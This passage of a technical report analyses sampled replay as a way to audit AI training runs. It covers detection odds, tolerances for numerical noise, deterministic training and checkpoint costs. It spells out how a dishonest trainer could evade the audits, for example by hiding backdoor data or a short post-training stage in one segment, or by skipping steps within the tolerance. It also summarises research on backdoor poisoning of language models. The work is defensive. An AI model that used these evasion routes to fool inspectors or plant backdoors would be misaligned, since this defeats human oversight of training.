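How much a company must fabricate depends on what it wants to gain. A company that exaggerates how long it trained a model has to invent every segment it skipped, which might be a tenth of the run. A company that hides a little forbidden data may have to falsify only one segment. We assume for now that a false segment always fails when the inspector replays it.

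### Claiming training that never happened

If a tenth of the declared run never happened, a tenth of the segments are false, and 29 random draws have a 95 per cent chance of exposing the trainer. An exaggeration of 1 per cent would take 299 draws to expose with the same probability, but it would save the trainer very little and hardly make the model look better. Skipping a few steps in each segment doesn't help the trainer either, because every segment is then false.

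Sampling works less well when a rule requires a short stage of training and the trainer skips it. A government might require developers to train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and Choi and colleagues mention safety-enhancing data as something an auditor may want to confirm. Such training can take very little compute. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training the model took 2.788 million chip-hours. Only 5,000 of them, or 0.18 per cent, went into the final stage, which among other things aligned the model with human preferences. If an inspector divides such a run into many segments of equal chip time, they need 1,669 random draws for a 95 per cent chance of hitting that stage.

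### Hiding compute

A trainer can conceal that a run was larger than the rules allow by falsifying a single segment, if inspectors look only at the record of that run. The trainer declares a run just below the limit but does any amount of undeclared training between two neighbouring checkpoints. The weights may move suspiciously far in that segment, but a random sample of segments will probably miss it.

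Inspectors can make this much harder by accounting for the chips as well. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a data centre could keep a register of everything its chips did. Inspectors would re-run part of the declared work, and the owner would then show that too few chip-hours were left over for a violation. The owner would therefore have to explain every hidden chip-hour by declaring work that never took place, so the false share of the declared work would be at least the hidden compute divided by the total.

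For a large developer, that share can still be small. A company that runs 100,000 chips all year has 876 million chip-hours. A secret run as big as all of DeepSeek-V3's training would use 0.3 per cent of them, assuming similar chips. The inspector would need about 940 draws from everything the company declared, including the everyday running of finished models, to have a 95 per cent chance of finding false work of that size. Finding ten times as much false work would take 93 draws.

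Baker and colleagues point out that a trainer can also inflate its declared compute in ways that replay doesn't reveal. It might claim to have run the same job several times when it ran it once, or submit code with useless calculations that it never carried out. Each declared result still follows from the declared computation, so every replay succeeds, however many segments the inspector draws. Baker and colleagues suggest searching the declarations for near-duplicates and checking the code for unused calculations. They expect the code check to be harder.

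Training code could also overwrite the weights with values prepared in advance instead of calculating an update. Replaying that code would produce the same weights, so the check would pass. To prevent this, the inspector could require the code to have the structure of ordinary training, with separate functions for the loss, the gradient and the update.

### Concealing data used throughout the run

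If a trainer mixes forbidden data into the whole run, a randomly drawn segment is likely to contain some of it. The Allen Institute for AI trained the 32-billion-weight version of Olmo 3, its open language model, on 5.5 trillion tokens in the main stage, in batches of 8 million tokens (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). That makes about 690,000 steps, or 690 segments of 1,000 steps each.

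If a trainer secretly shuffled copyrighted books into the data for such a run, and the books made up 0.1 per cent of it, each segment would contain about 8 million tokens from them, so a single replay would draw a false segment. Even if the books made up only a millionth of the data, each segment would contain about 8,000 tokens from them on average, enough for several short extracts, and nearly every segment would be false.

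A trainer who expects inspections could instead train on the books in one stretch. At 0.1 per cent of the data, the books would fill about 690 steps, which fit into a single segment. Concentrating data does not necessarily make it less useful. Ettinger and colleagues saved much of their best material on mathematics and code for a separate stage of 100 billion tokens near the end of training.

Large amounts of data are harder to hide in a few segments. If the forbidden material makes up a tenth of all training and the inspectors can account for the chips, the trainer has to falsify about a tenth of its declared work, and 29 draws give a 95% chance of picking at least one falsified segment. Inspectors can therefore use a few dozen replays to enforce a ban on large-scale use of a kind of data, but not to show that the trainer used none of it.

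### Adding a capability in a late stage

During pretraining, language models learn to predict text. Later stages, together called post-training, teach them to follow instructions and solve problems. Developers increasingly do this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the kinds of attempts that scored well more likely.

Recent progress has depended heavily on these later stages. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, says that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so post-training accounted for 18 months of gains. OpenAI has since published figures on how well its pretrained models predict text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) sees little difference between the figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress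 from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, although pretraining has improved again since. The comparison is rough because a change of tokenizer may have distorted it.

The later stages differ enormously in how much compute they take. Ettinger and colleagues give enough detail to estimate the shares for their model:

| Stage of Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Chip-days | Share of the total |
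|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 5.5 trillion tokens | 40,704 | 82% |
| Midtraining on selected data, two runs of 100 billion tokens | 1,536 | 3% |
| Training on long documents, 100 billion tokens | 1,024 | 2% |
| Fine-tuning on worked examples, four runs with different learning rates | 1,536 | 3% |
| Extended reinforcement learning | 4,704 | 10% |

The total leaves out a stage of preference tuning and the first five days of reinforcement learning, because the cost breakdown doesn't list their overall chip counts. Some figures include evaluation time.

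Other evidence suggests that reinforcement learning could take a larger share. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) calculates how best to divide a fixed budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20 per cent for a model with 50 million weights to 28 per cent for one with 680 million. These models are tiny by current standards, and the trend may not continue. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), the best share for reinforcement learning rises and then falls as the budget grows, and pretraining always gets the largest share.

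Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes programming software, spent more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than on pretraining the underlying model. The consultancy infers that post-training now outweighs pretraining at the leading developers generally, but one company's disclosure is weak evidence for that. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, reports that Scale AI, which supplies training data to several large developers, now works mostly on reinforcement learning, but what customers order from one supplier doesn't show how they divide their compute.

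A trainer who declares a harmless late stage but carries out a different one could therefore be falsifying anywhere from 0.2 per cent to more than half of the run. The inspector needs 29 draws if the false stage is a tenth of the run, like Olmo's extended reinforcement learning, and 1,669 if it is as short as DeepSeek-V3's.

The trainer may not have to falsify the whole stage, though. It could truthfully declare a harmless stage and swap in a more capable checkpoint in the last segment. It could also keep the whole record truthful and add the capability afterwards, leaving no false segment to find. The inspector would then have to notice that the model in use differs from the one declared, or that some compute is missing. The missing compute could be very small. DeepSeek's 5,000 chip-hours is about two and a half hours on the 2,048-chip cluster it used for pretraining. If inspectors couldn't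 explain 1 per cent of the whole run's chip time, the gap could hide that stage five times over.

A short stage can also add abilities that took much more compute to create. DeepSeek-V3 learned some of its reasoning from DeepSeek's R1 models, and the 5,000 hours exclude the compute used to train those models. Nobody seems to have measured how short a late stage could be and still add a dangerous capability, so the inspector has no well-founded minimum to plan for.

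### Changing behaviour with very little data

Some changes to a model's behaviour take almost no data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied how many harmful documents an outsider would need to add to the training data to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain phrase. In their main experiment, the phrase made the model produce gibberish. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights each.

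Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of every size they tested, while 100 were not. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this made no noticeable difference. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 per cent of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. When they repeated the test with fine-tuning, the number of poisoned documents again mattered much more than their share of the data.

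This is the worst case for sampling, because a fixed number of documents makes up a smaller share of a larger run. One batch in Olmo 3's main stage holds nearly 20 times as many tokens as all 250 documents. If only one of the 690,000 steps were false, an inspector who could replay single steps would have a 0.04 per cent chance of selecting it in 300 random draws.

The result depends on how widely the documents are scattered. If 250 documents fell at random into a run of 1,000 segments, they would land in about 220 segments, and 12 draws would have a 95 per cent chance of selecting at least one of those. But a trainer can put all 250 documents in one segment, and the inspector should plan for that.

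Nguyen and colleagues sampled ten segments per run. If a single segment had been altered, the chance of selecting it would have been 12 per cent in their shortest runs, which had 83 segments, and 1.5 per cent in their longest, which had about 660. For a 95 per cent chance, they would have had to replay 79 segments in the shortest runs and about 630 in the longest.

The poisoning results have two limits as evidence about a cheating trainer. They show that 250 documents can make a model produce gibberish, but not that so few could teach it to do anything difficult. Souly and colleagues also studied outsiders who tamper with data that the trainer uses in good faith. If the trainer declares that data, including the harmful documents, every segment replays correctly. Replay can reveal only documents that the trainer left out of the record, so the inspector has to examine the declared data to find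 the others.

### What a few hundred replays would expose

The table applies these estimates to a run of 1,000 equal segments. If a secret run takes compute from elsewhere, the segments represent all the work the trainer declared.

| What the trainer wants | False segments it needs | Draws for 95% detection | Detection with 300 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| To hide data it used in every segment | 1,000 | 1 | Certain |
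| To claim training when a tenth of it never happened | 100 | 29 | Practically certain |
| To falsify a late stage as long as Olmo 3's midtraining | 30 | 94 | Practically certain |
| To hide a secret run worth 1% of its compute, with chips accounted for | 10 | 258 | 97% |
| To falsify a late stage as short as DeepSeek-V3's | 2 | 777 | 51% |
| To hide extra compute in one segment, with chips not accounted for | 1 | 950 | 30% |
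| To change a behaviour with a few hundred documents | 1 | 950 | 30% |

A few hundred random replays would therefore expose cheating that takes up at least 1 per cent of the declared work. They would probably miss a change confined to one segment, however important it was. Baker and colleagues conclude much the same about records that join parts of different runs, and recommend running tests that need little compute on every segment instead. Those tests check for jumps in the weights or missing memorisation, but training on a few hundred extra documents may well cause neither.

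### Why the violation has to be named first

An inspector who chooses 300 replays without first specifying which violation to detect is in effect tolerating fabrication of less than about 1 per cent of the run. That tolerance may be acceptable under a limit on training compute, since exceeding the limit by 1 per cent hardly matters, but it would make the inspection useless under a ban on planting backdoors.

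One of three example goals in Scher and Thiergart's survey of verification methods is to confirm that known chips are not carrying out a training run above an agreed size. They warn that future agreements may have to deal with post-training or the use of finished models instead. A sampling plan designed for that compute limit would not carry over to a rule on post-training, where the violation might be a few thousand chip-hours. Choi and colleagues leave open which differences between the declared and the real data should count, because inspectors have different aims.

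The rule also needs a unit. Nuclear inspectors count kilograms, but the size of a training stage depends on whether one counts tokens, arithmetic operations or chip time. Epoch AI, a research organisation, assumes in its cost estimates that chips reach 15 to 35 per cent of their top speed in pretraining and 5 to 20 per cent in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of these ranges, a reinforcement learning stage with 20 per cent of the operations takes a third of the chip time. If the whole stage is fabricated, the inspector needs 14 draws when segments have equal numbers of operations, but eight when they have equal chip time.

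Before training starts, rule-makers have to decide the smallest violation that matters, because the trainer must save checkpoints at suitable intervals during the run. If they later decide that a 500-step violation matters, but the trainer saved a checkpoint only every 10,000 steps, the inspector will have to replay 10,000 steps to check one segment, which is 20 times the length of the violation.

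If a rule counts a single hidden document as a violation, sampling isn't enough to enforce it, and the inspector has to replay everything or rely on other evidence, such as tests of the finished model. It would be more honest to ban only amounts of data or compute that sampling can detect, and to leave smaller changes to those other methods.

### Replaying late stages in full

Replaying a whole stage removes chance, and for a short stage it takes little compute. An inspector could replay all of DeepSeek-V3's post-training using 0.18 per cent of the original chip time. Including the preceding stage, which taught the model to handle longer texts, would raise this to 4.4 per cent. For Olmo 3.1, replaying everything after pretraining would take about 18 per cent of the chip time in the table of stages, or 8 per cent without the extended reinforcement learning.

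Suppose an inspector can replay 308 of a run's 1,000 segments. If the inspector draws all 308 at random, a single false segment has a 31 per cent chance of selection wherever it is. If the inspector replays all of the last 50 segments and draws the other 258 at random from the rest of the run, the inspector is certain to select a false segment among the last 50 and still has a 27 per cent chance of selecting one from earlier in the run. The second method looks better if a trainer can gain more from falsifying a late segment.

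The trainer would then try to cheat elsewhere, perhaps by adding the forbidden material just before the late stages begin or after the declared run has ended. Souly and colleagues changed their models' behaviour during pretraining as well as fine-tuning, so an inspector can't assume that early changes are harmless. Besides replaying the late stages in full, the inspector therefore has to replay random segments of pretraining and check that the model in use is the one declared.

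Reinforcement learning is harder to replay than ordinary training. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) divides the compute for reinforcement learning into generating the model's attempts at the tasks, scoring them and updating the weights. An inspector has to check all three parts. If the inspector saved work by accepting the recorded attempts and scores and repeating only the updates, the trainer could present text from another source as the model's own attempts, and the updates would still replay correctly. Baker and colleagues add that someone would have to verify that the trainer did not generate the data in a way that helps it to cheat.

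Parallel runs and model merging complicate inspection further. Ettinger and colleagues split midtraining into two parallel runs, then merged the models. For fine-tuning, they tried four learning rates in parallel and again used merging. The inspector has to replay every run that went into a merged model and account for the chips used by any discarded runs. Training steps alone can't produce a merged model, so the trainer must record the merge as a separate operation. Otherwise, an honest trainer will appear to have fabricated a segment.

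Replaying the late stages in full becomes less attractive as they grow. If reinforcement learning takes up 28 per cent of the run, replaying all of it takes more than a quarter of the original compute, and for a model like Composer 1.5 it would apparently take more than half. The inspector could instead sample segments within the stage. If the stage has 280 segments and a trainer would need to falsify at least ten of them, 72 draws give a 95 per cent chance of detection. If one false segment is enough, the inspector needs 266 draws for the same chance and might as well replay all 280.

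## Whether a replayed fabrication is always recognised

The sample sizes so far are based on the assumption that a false segment always fails replay and an honest one always passes. Neither is certain, because chips round numbers differently and the inspector has to accept small mismatches. A fabrication small enough to look like rounding can pass, and an honest segment can occasionally fail because of rounding differences.

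### Why honest replays differ

Computers keep only a limited number of digits and round after every operation, so the order of additions can affect the total. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in 32-bit arithmetic. Adding 0.000001 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives zero, because rounding removes the small number. Subtracting 100 million from itself first and then adding 0.000001 gives the correct answer, 0.000001.

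A graphics chip (GPU) splits long sums among many parallel processors. In the fastest versions of attention, the operation that relates the words of a text to each other, each processor adds its share as soon as it finishes, so the order of additions changes from run to run. Qiang and colleagues repeated a gradient calculation ten times on the same hardware. The largest difference in any entry averaged 0.0002 in one setting and 0.0005 in another. Fixing the order of additions eliminated the differences.

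Most machine-learning software has a deterministic mode that fixes the order of operations on one machine, but an inspector with a different chip can still get different weights. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain why in *OPEN-1B*. Chips split up sums differently, some round once where others round twice, and some treat extremely small numbers as zero. The chips' random number generators also produce different numbers from the same seed.

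Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same networks on three types of Nvidia GPU with identical seeds and deterministic settings. Repeated runs on the same type of GPU gave identical results, but the weights diverged between types.

### Setting the tolerance

The inspector needs a measure of the mismatch and a limit on it. Nguyen and colleagues divide the gap by the distance the weights moved during the replay:

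$$e = \frac{\lVert \hat W - W_{\text{end}}\rVert}{\lVert \hat W - W_{\text{start}}\rVert}$$

If the trainer did nothing and declared the starting weights as the ending weights, $e$ is exactly 1. A similar formula from Choi and colleagues would give 2, because it divides by the average of the replayed and declared movement. An inspector therefore can't use a tolerance from one system in the other.

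Jia and colleagues instead divide the gap by the average distance between two unrelated models with the same architecture and dataset. On this scale, a jump to a stolen model stands out. But the weights move very little late in training, so a replay could miss the reported weights by as much as they moved over the whole segment and still look close.

To set the limit, SciCheck's verifier trains a model of its own under the same settings, replays segments of that run and records the errors $e_i$. The tolerance is

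$$\delta = \max\left(10\cdot\max_i e_i,\; 10^{-4}\right)$$

or ten times the worst honest error, with a small minimum in case the replays match almost perfectly.

Su and colleagues calibrated their limits on the first 100 steps of a run, using a mixture of GPU types, and tested them on the next 3,000 honest steps. In their test on a model with about 1 billion weights, the honest steps stayed within the limits. Honest differences were largest early in training, so limits based on the first steps are loose later in the run, which also gives a cheater more room.

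### What a loose tolerance lets through

SciCheck's tolerances for its image-classifying network (CNN) ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. Each tolerance was ten times the worst error on honest segments in calibration, so those worst errors ranged from 0.5 to 8.4 per cent of the distance covered.

Even with this margin, the spot-check rejected about 3 per cent of honest CNN runs, though it rejected none from the other two networks. Three of the false alarms came from the medium-sized CNN. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated those runs in two further experiments with newly trained verifiers, the spot-check raised no false alarms, which suggests that an unlucky calibration caused the original ones.

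A loose tolerance also explains why the partly computed segment in SciCheck's fabrication test passed. The replay missed its declared end by 58 per cent of the distance although only 15 of its 50 steps were missing, because training steps don't all point the same way and partly cancel. If their directions were random, the distance covered would grow with the square root of the number of steps, and the error would be about $\sqrt{15/50}$, or 55 per cent. The measured value is close to that, so the square root offers a rough guide to other cases:

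| Steps skipped out of 50 | Error if all steps point the same way | Error if directions are random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 14% |
| 5 | 10% | 32% |
| 15 | 30% | 55% |
| 30 | 60% | 77% |

By this estimate, with a tolerance of 0.84, a trainer could compute only 20 of every 50 steps, claim a run two and a half times as long as the real one, and pass even if every segment were replayed. With a tolerance of 0.05, replay would easily catch this and would probably catch a single skipped step. Nguyen and colleagues did not test this kind of cheating, and the unchanged checkpoints they did test were about the easiest fabrication to recognise.

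Small changes are harder to detect in longer segments. One extra step would shift the end of a 50-step segment by roughly 14 per cent of the distance the weights move over that segment, but would shift the end of a 1,000-step segment by about 3 per cent. A trainer who uses one batch to train on a few hundred undeclared documents could therefore pass a replay of a 1,000-step segment with a 5 per cent tolerance, even if the inspector sampled the segment containing that batch.

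A trainer can also use the full tolerance in every segment, because each replay starts from that segment's declared checkpoint. Honest rounding differences should mostly point in unrelated directions, but a cheater can choose deviations that all push the weights the same way. With 1,000 segments and a 5 per cent tolerance, these deviations could add up to as much as 50 segments' worth of movement, though later training may undo some of it. An inspector could check whether the errors from different replays point in similar directions, much as nuclear inspectors add up many small shortfalls.

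### How many more draws the inspector needs

Let $q$ be the recognition rate, the chance that a fabricated segment fails once the inspector has drawn it. A random draw exposes the trainer only if it picks a fabricated segment, with probability $s$, and the replay recognises it. Each draw therefore succeeds with probability $sq$, and the number needed is

$$k = \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-sq)}$$

For 95 per cent detection, this gives:

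| Recognition rate | Draws if 10% of segments are fabricated | Draws if 1% are fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 29 | 299 |
| 90% | 32 | 332 |
| 50% | 59 | 598 |
| 10% | 299 | 2,995 |

Halving the recognition rate roughly doubles the number of draws. That is manageable in a long run with many fabricated segments, but a short run may not have enough segments. Suppose ten of 1,000 segments are false. At a recognition rate of 50 per cent, the inspector needs about 517 different segments instead of 258. At 10 per cent, even replaying the whole run gives only a 65 per cent chance of detection, because all ten fabrications pass with probability $0.9^{10}$. If only one segment is false, the chance of detection cannot exceed the recognition rate.

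The formula also treats $q$ as fixed, although the trainer can influence it by choosing the kind of fabrication. SciCheck's replays caught every fully invented segment that was sampled, so $q$ was 100 per cent for those. But $q$ could be zero for a trainer who skips few enough steps to stay within the tolerance. An inspector should therefore have people who know the tolerance make the smallest fabrications that would be useful to a cheater, and measure $q$ on those.

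### How often honest runs fail

A stricter tolerance recognises more fabrications but also fails more honest segments. If an honest segment fails with probability $f$, the false alarm rate, and the errors are independent, an honest run passes $k$ replays with probability

$$(1-f)^k$$

A false alarm rate of one in a thousand sounds low, but over 299 draws it leads the inspector to accuse about 26 per cent of honest runs. The table gives the share accused for other values:

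| False alarm rate per segment | 29 draws | 299 draws | 2,995 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25% | 95% | Practically all |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |

More draws therefore improve detection only if the false alarm rate is low enough. SciCheck rejected 3 per cent of honest CNN runs using ten draws per run, which would correspond to a false alarm rate of about 0.3 per cent per segment if the errors were independent. At that rate, about 8 per cent of honest runs would be rejected with 29 draws, the number that Nguyen and colleagues calculate for catching a run that is one-tenth fabricated.

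An inspector who makes 299 draws per run needs a false alarm rate below about one in 30,000 per replay to accuse fewer than 1 per cent of honest runs. To establish that rate with 95 per cent confidence, testers would need about 89,000 honest replays without a failure. If they ran 3,000 and all passed, they could conclude with the same confidence only that the rate is below about 0.1 per cent.

The false alarm rate can also vary within a run. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), which describes random checks on training with private data, therefore calculates the chance of wrongly stopping each recorded honest run separately, without assuming that numerical errors stay constant throughout the run. It estimates this chance for only one run that was not used for calibration, which is little evidence of how much the chance varies between runs.

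If $b$ honest segments would fail replay and the inspector selects each segment with probability $r$, the chance of a false accusation is $1-(1-r)^b$. If the inspector replays 30 per cent of the run, a single such segment leads to a false accusation 30 per cent of the time.

### Replaying again or allowing some failures

The simplest remedy is to replay a failed segment a second time and count the failure only if it recurs. If the two results are independent, the false alarm rate falls from $f$ to $f^2$. With $f$ at 0.1 per cent and 299 draws, the share of honest runs that are accused falls from 26 per cent to 0.03 per cent. An honest run needs only about 0.3 additional replays on average.

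A fabricated segment also has to fail twice to be recognised, so the recognition rate falls from $q$ to $q^2$ if the two results are independent. With $q$ at 90 per cent, the inspector would need 369 draws instead of 332 to have a 95 per cent chance of catching fabrication of 1 per cent of segments. A completely invented segment should fail every replay, so requiring a second failure does not lower its recognition rate.

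Another option is to accept a run with a set number of failures. The inspector then has to draw more segments, which produces more false alarms. The next table assumes a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, perfect recognition and a target of 95 per cent detection when 1 per cent of segments are false:

| Rule | Draws | Honest runs accused |
|---|---|---|
| One failure is enough | 299 | 26% |
| A segment must fail twice | 299 | 0.03% |
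| One failed segment allowed | 473 | 8% |
| Two failed segments allowed | 628 | 3% |

Allowing failures is worse on both counts. It also lets a trainer who needs only one false segment pass inspection, since the inspector will disregard its failure even after replaying the entire run. A second replay is better if its errors are independent of the first replay's.

### When repetition does not help

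The second replay often repeats the first one's error. If the inspector's chip adds numbers in a different order from the trainer's and its software is deterministic, replaying the segment again on that chip gives exactly the same weights as the first replay, and the same failure. Replaying on another type of chip is more informative, and using the trainer's type is better still.

Even then, the inspector compares every replay with the same declared weights. If rounding took the original run unusually far from the typical result, all the replays will differ from those weights by a similar amount. Suppose half of all false alarms have causes like this, which persist across replays. A second replay then reduces the false alarm rate only from 0.1 to about 0.05 per cent, and the inspector still accuses 14 per cent of honest runs over 299 draws. Further replays hardly reduce these rates.

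Repetition can't expose a fabrication that lies within the tolerance either. Alimoğlu demonstrated this in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) with AI workflows, which are chains of language-model calls, searches and other tools. In his tests, a challenger re-ran the language-model stage up to five times and measured how much each answer differed in meaning from the declared one. It accepted the declared answer if the median difference was at most 0.608, although honest answers typically differed by only 0.088.

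This threshold caught every answer taken from an unrelated question. But when the dishonest party gave a confident wrong answer to the right question, the typical distance was 0.240, and the challenger caught only three of 29 such answers with one re-run and two with five. Extra re-runs estimate the distance more precisely, so they make acceptance more certain when the true distance is below the threshold.

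Alimoğlu then set a separate threshold for each case, equal to the average distance between the five re-runs plus one standard deviation. This rule caught 19 of the 29 wrong answers and accepted all 15 honest ones. The best fixed threshold that also accepted all 15 caught only nine. But with three re-runs, the new rule rejected three of the 15 honest answers, because so few re-runs gave a poor estimate of the normal spread. With only 15 honest cases, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 18 per cent even when none are rejected.

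The results don't show how many training segments to draw, because the "sample size" in the title is the number of times the challenger repeats one stage. Comparing the meaning of texts is also very different from comparing weights. The point about thresholds does apply to training segments, since a single tolerance for the whole run has to accommodate the noisiest honest segment, which makes it too loose for the others.

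An inspector could adapt the method by replaying each drawn segment five times on different chips and checking whether the declared end is about as close to the replayed ends as they are to each other. The replays shouldn't all use one type of chip in deterministic mode, because their results would then be identical and an honest trainer who used different chips would fail. Nobody has tested this rule on training, and a cheater could still aim for a deviation within the normal spread.

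### Making training exactly repeatable

The tolerance can be zero if an honest replay produces bit-identical weights. Replay then reveals any deviation that changes a segment's declared final weights, even a single added document. Rounding no longer causes false alarms, but hardware faults and software errors still can. The inspector still has to sample a segment that contains a deviation, so the basic sampling formula again gives the detection probability.

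Srivastava and colleagues achieved this in 2024 for small models on different types of GPU. Their trainer calculated with 64-bit numbers and rounded the results to 32 bits after each layer, which removed most of the differences between chips. Occasionally, two chips' results fell on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so the trainer recorded which way it had rounded values near a boundary, and the inspector copied that choice when needed.

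The inspector needed only about 20 to 25 such corrections per step. The weights matched exactly across three types of Nvidia GPU, both for an image classifier with 23 million weights and for a fine-tuned GPT-2 with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and replay took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

A dishonest trainer could choose some of the rounding directions to its advantage. Srivastava and colleagues think this leaves too little freedom to plant a chosen backdoor, but they call for more research. Arun and colleagues object that the method relies on all differences staying in the extra digits, which nobody can guarantee.

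RepOps, the library that Arun and colleagues built for Verde, instead makes every chip add numbers in the same order. In a matrix multiplication, for example, the chip can calculate the entries of the result in parallel but must add the terms of each entry one after another. The slowdown varies with the model and chip. The 1-billion-weight Llama model took 67 per cent longer to train on an A100 and 374 per cent longer on the smaller T4. A language model with 66 million weights took about four times as long as normal on the A100, probably because small models leave more of the chip idle when it can't freely divide the work.

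Donaghy and colleagues extended RepOps to a whole cluster and trained Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, on 48 Nvidia H100 chips. They fixed the order in which the chips combine their gradients and made the sequence of training data independent of the number of chips. An auditor can therefore repeat any step on a single Nvidia or Apple GPU, or even a CPU, by computing each chip's share in turn, and the result should match the cluster's exactly.

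On the full cluster, ordinary training software processed 5.2 times as many tokens per second. The ratio was 6.7 when the comparison included the hashes that Open-1B's trainers recorded after every step, which took about six seconds each. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove most of this delay by computing the hashes on the GPUs.

They also used 8-bit numbers to speed up much of the arithmetic. With 16-bit numbers, the reproducible version would have been almost nine times slower than ordinary training. The 8-bit arithmetic affected the model's quality, though. After 400 billion tokens, its loss differed by about 0.2 from that of an ordinary 16-bit run.

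Exact repetition is easier if the inspector uses the same type of chip as the trainer. According to Qiang and colleagues, most operations in a language model are easy to make deterministic on one type of chip. The main exception is the gradient calculation for attention, where a deterministic version can reduce speed by up to 37.9 per cent.

Their improved schedule makes that deterministic calculation up to 1.28 times as fast. It saves about 5 per cent on average over a complete block of the network, because attention is only part of the computation. They report similar gains from internal use on thousands of GPUs, so deterministic training already seems practical at that scale.

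Reinforcement learning has a further problem, because the model generates text during training. A tiny rounding difference can change one word, which may change everything the model writes after it. Allowing a tolerance on the weights can't account for such changes. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) explains that the model's answers can also depend on how many requests the chip processes together. Developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, removed this dependence with about 34 per cent overhead in text generation. They then worked with another project and made reinforcement learning fully reproducible.

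If an inspector can obtain the trainer's type of chip, deterministic training on that chip looks like the best option. The alternative, making results match on any chip as Open-1B does, would slow the entire run about fivefold. The trainer would use the compute of about four extra runs to make a sample of replays exact.

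## What sampled replay costs in compute and storage

An inspector can replay a small part of a run only if the trainer divides the run into many segments, which means saving many checkpoints. For a large model, storing those checkpoints can cost more than the replays. The trainer can avoid most of this expense by deleting checkpoints during the run, but the inspector then can't replay from the deleted checkpoints.

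### The replay share

If a run has $T$ steps and the inspector replays $k$ segments of $\ell$ steps each, the share of the training that has to be repeated is

$$\frac{k\ell}{T} = \frac{k}{N}$$

because the number of segments $N$ is $T/\ell$. With 299 draws, enough for a 95 per cent chance of catching a fabrication of 1 per cent, the replay share is 30 per cent for a run of 1,000 segments. It falls to 3 per cent at 10,000 segments and 1 per cent at about 30,000. (The exact formula lowers the first figure to 26 per cent.)

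The share of training that the inspector replays equals the number of segments drawn divided by the number of checkpoints. For the same number of segments drawn, the inspector needs ten times as many checkpoints to replay a tenth as much.

This works only if the segments are shorter than the fabricated stretch. To find 500 consecutive fabricated steps in a run of 500,000, the inspector may have to replay 95 per cent of the run with 500-step segments, but only 3 per cent with five-step segments.

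The measurements of Nguyen and colleagues fit the formula well. They timed SciCheck's ten replays for three small networks, each with about 300,000 weights:

| Network | Segments | Replay share by the formula | Time for ten replays | Time to retrain | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle physics | 664 | 1.5% | 0.38 s | 24.8 s | 1.5% |
| Cats and dogs | 83 | 12% | 0.88 s | 7.0 s | 13% |
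| Handwritten digits | 199 | 5% | 0.34 s | 6.2 s | 5.5% |

SciCheck's whole procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model, although the replays never took more than 1.4 seconds. Most of the time went into the reference run, a complete training run that the verifier uses to set the tolerance and fit a statistical detector of unusual runs.

Without the detector, the replays were as accurate as the full procedure for two of the networks and slightly more accurate for the third. An inspector could leave the detector out and set the tolerance with a much shorter run, as Su and colleagues did with 100 steps. That matters most for a frontier model, because an inspector can't reuse a reference run for many submissions if nobody else trains with the same settings.

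### When segments become too short

The formula includes only training steps. An inspector also has to load checkpoints and check hashes, and the trainer has to compute those hashes. With very short segments, this extra work can far exceed the training.

Su and colleagues estimated the total for a run of a million steps that fine-tunes 24.9 million weights of a larger model. The last column extends their figures to the case with no replays at all, which leaves roughly the trainer's own work on the commitments:

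| Steps per segment | Added compute, 1% of segments audited | Added compute, 5% audited | Added compute with no audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 721% | 1,547% | about 510% |
| 100 | 10% | 29% | about 5% |
| 2,000 | 3.1% | 14.3% | about 0.3% |

The commitments alone would take as much compute as five training runs if each segment were one step long, but they take a negligible amount with 2,000-step segments. Auditing 5 per cent of the run still adds 14 per cent to the compute, partly because a committee of five does the checking.

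Drawing individual steps between checkpoints also means replaying steps that were not drawn. Xia and colleagues drew ten steps from a 100-step run with a checkpoint every five steps. Each replay had to start from the checkpoint before the drawn step, and some also had to cover the previous five steps to confirm a reported loss. The auditor found a false report at the eighth draw, after replaying 34 steps in total. The audit took 145 seconds, or 40 per cent of the training time.

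### How big the checkpoints are

In the usual format for training large models, a checkpoint takes 14 bytes per weight. Two bytes hold the 16-bit copy of the weight used for calculation. The other 12 hold a more precise 32-bit copy and the Adam optimizer's two running averages, at four bytes each (*TierCheck*, 2026).

Other sources give similar figures. *LLMTailor* (2026) puts a checkpoint at seven or more times the size of the 16-bit model, which is also at least 14 bytes per weight. *BitSnap* (2025) gives 2.3 terabytes for GPT-3, or about 13 bytes for each of its 175 billion weights. According to *DataStates-LLM* (2026), most of that space holds the optimizer state, which the trainer can't leave out.

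At 14 bytes per weight, the storage adds up as follows:

| Model size | One checkpoint | 1,000 checkpoints | 10,000 checkpoints |
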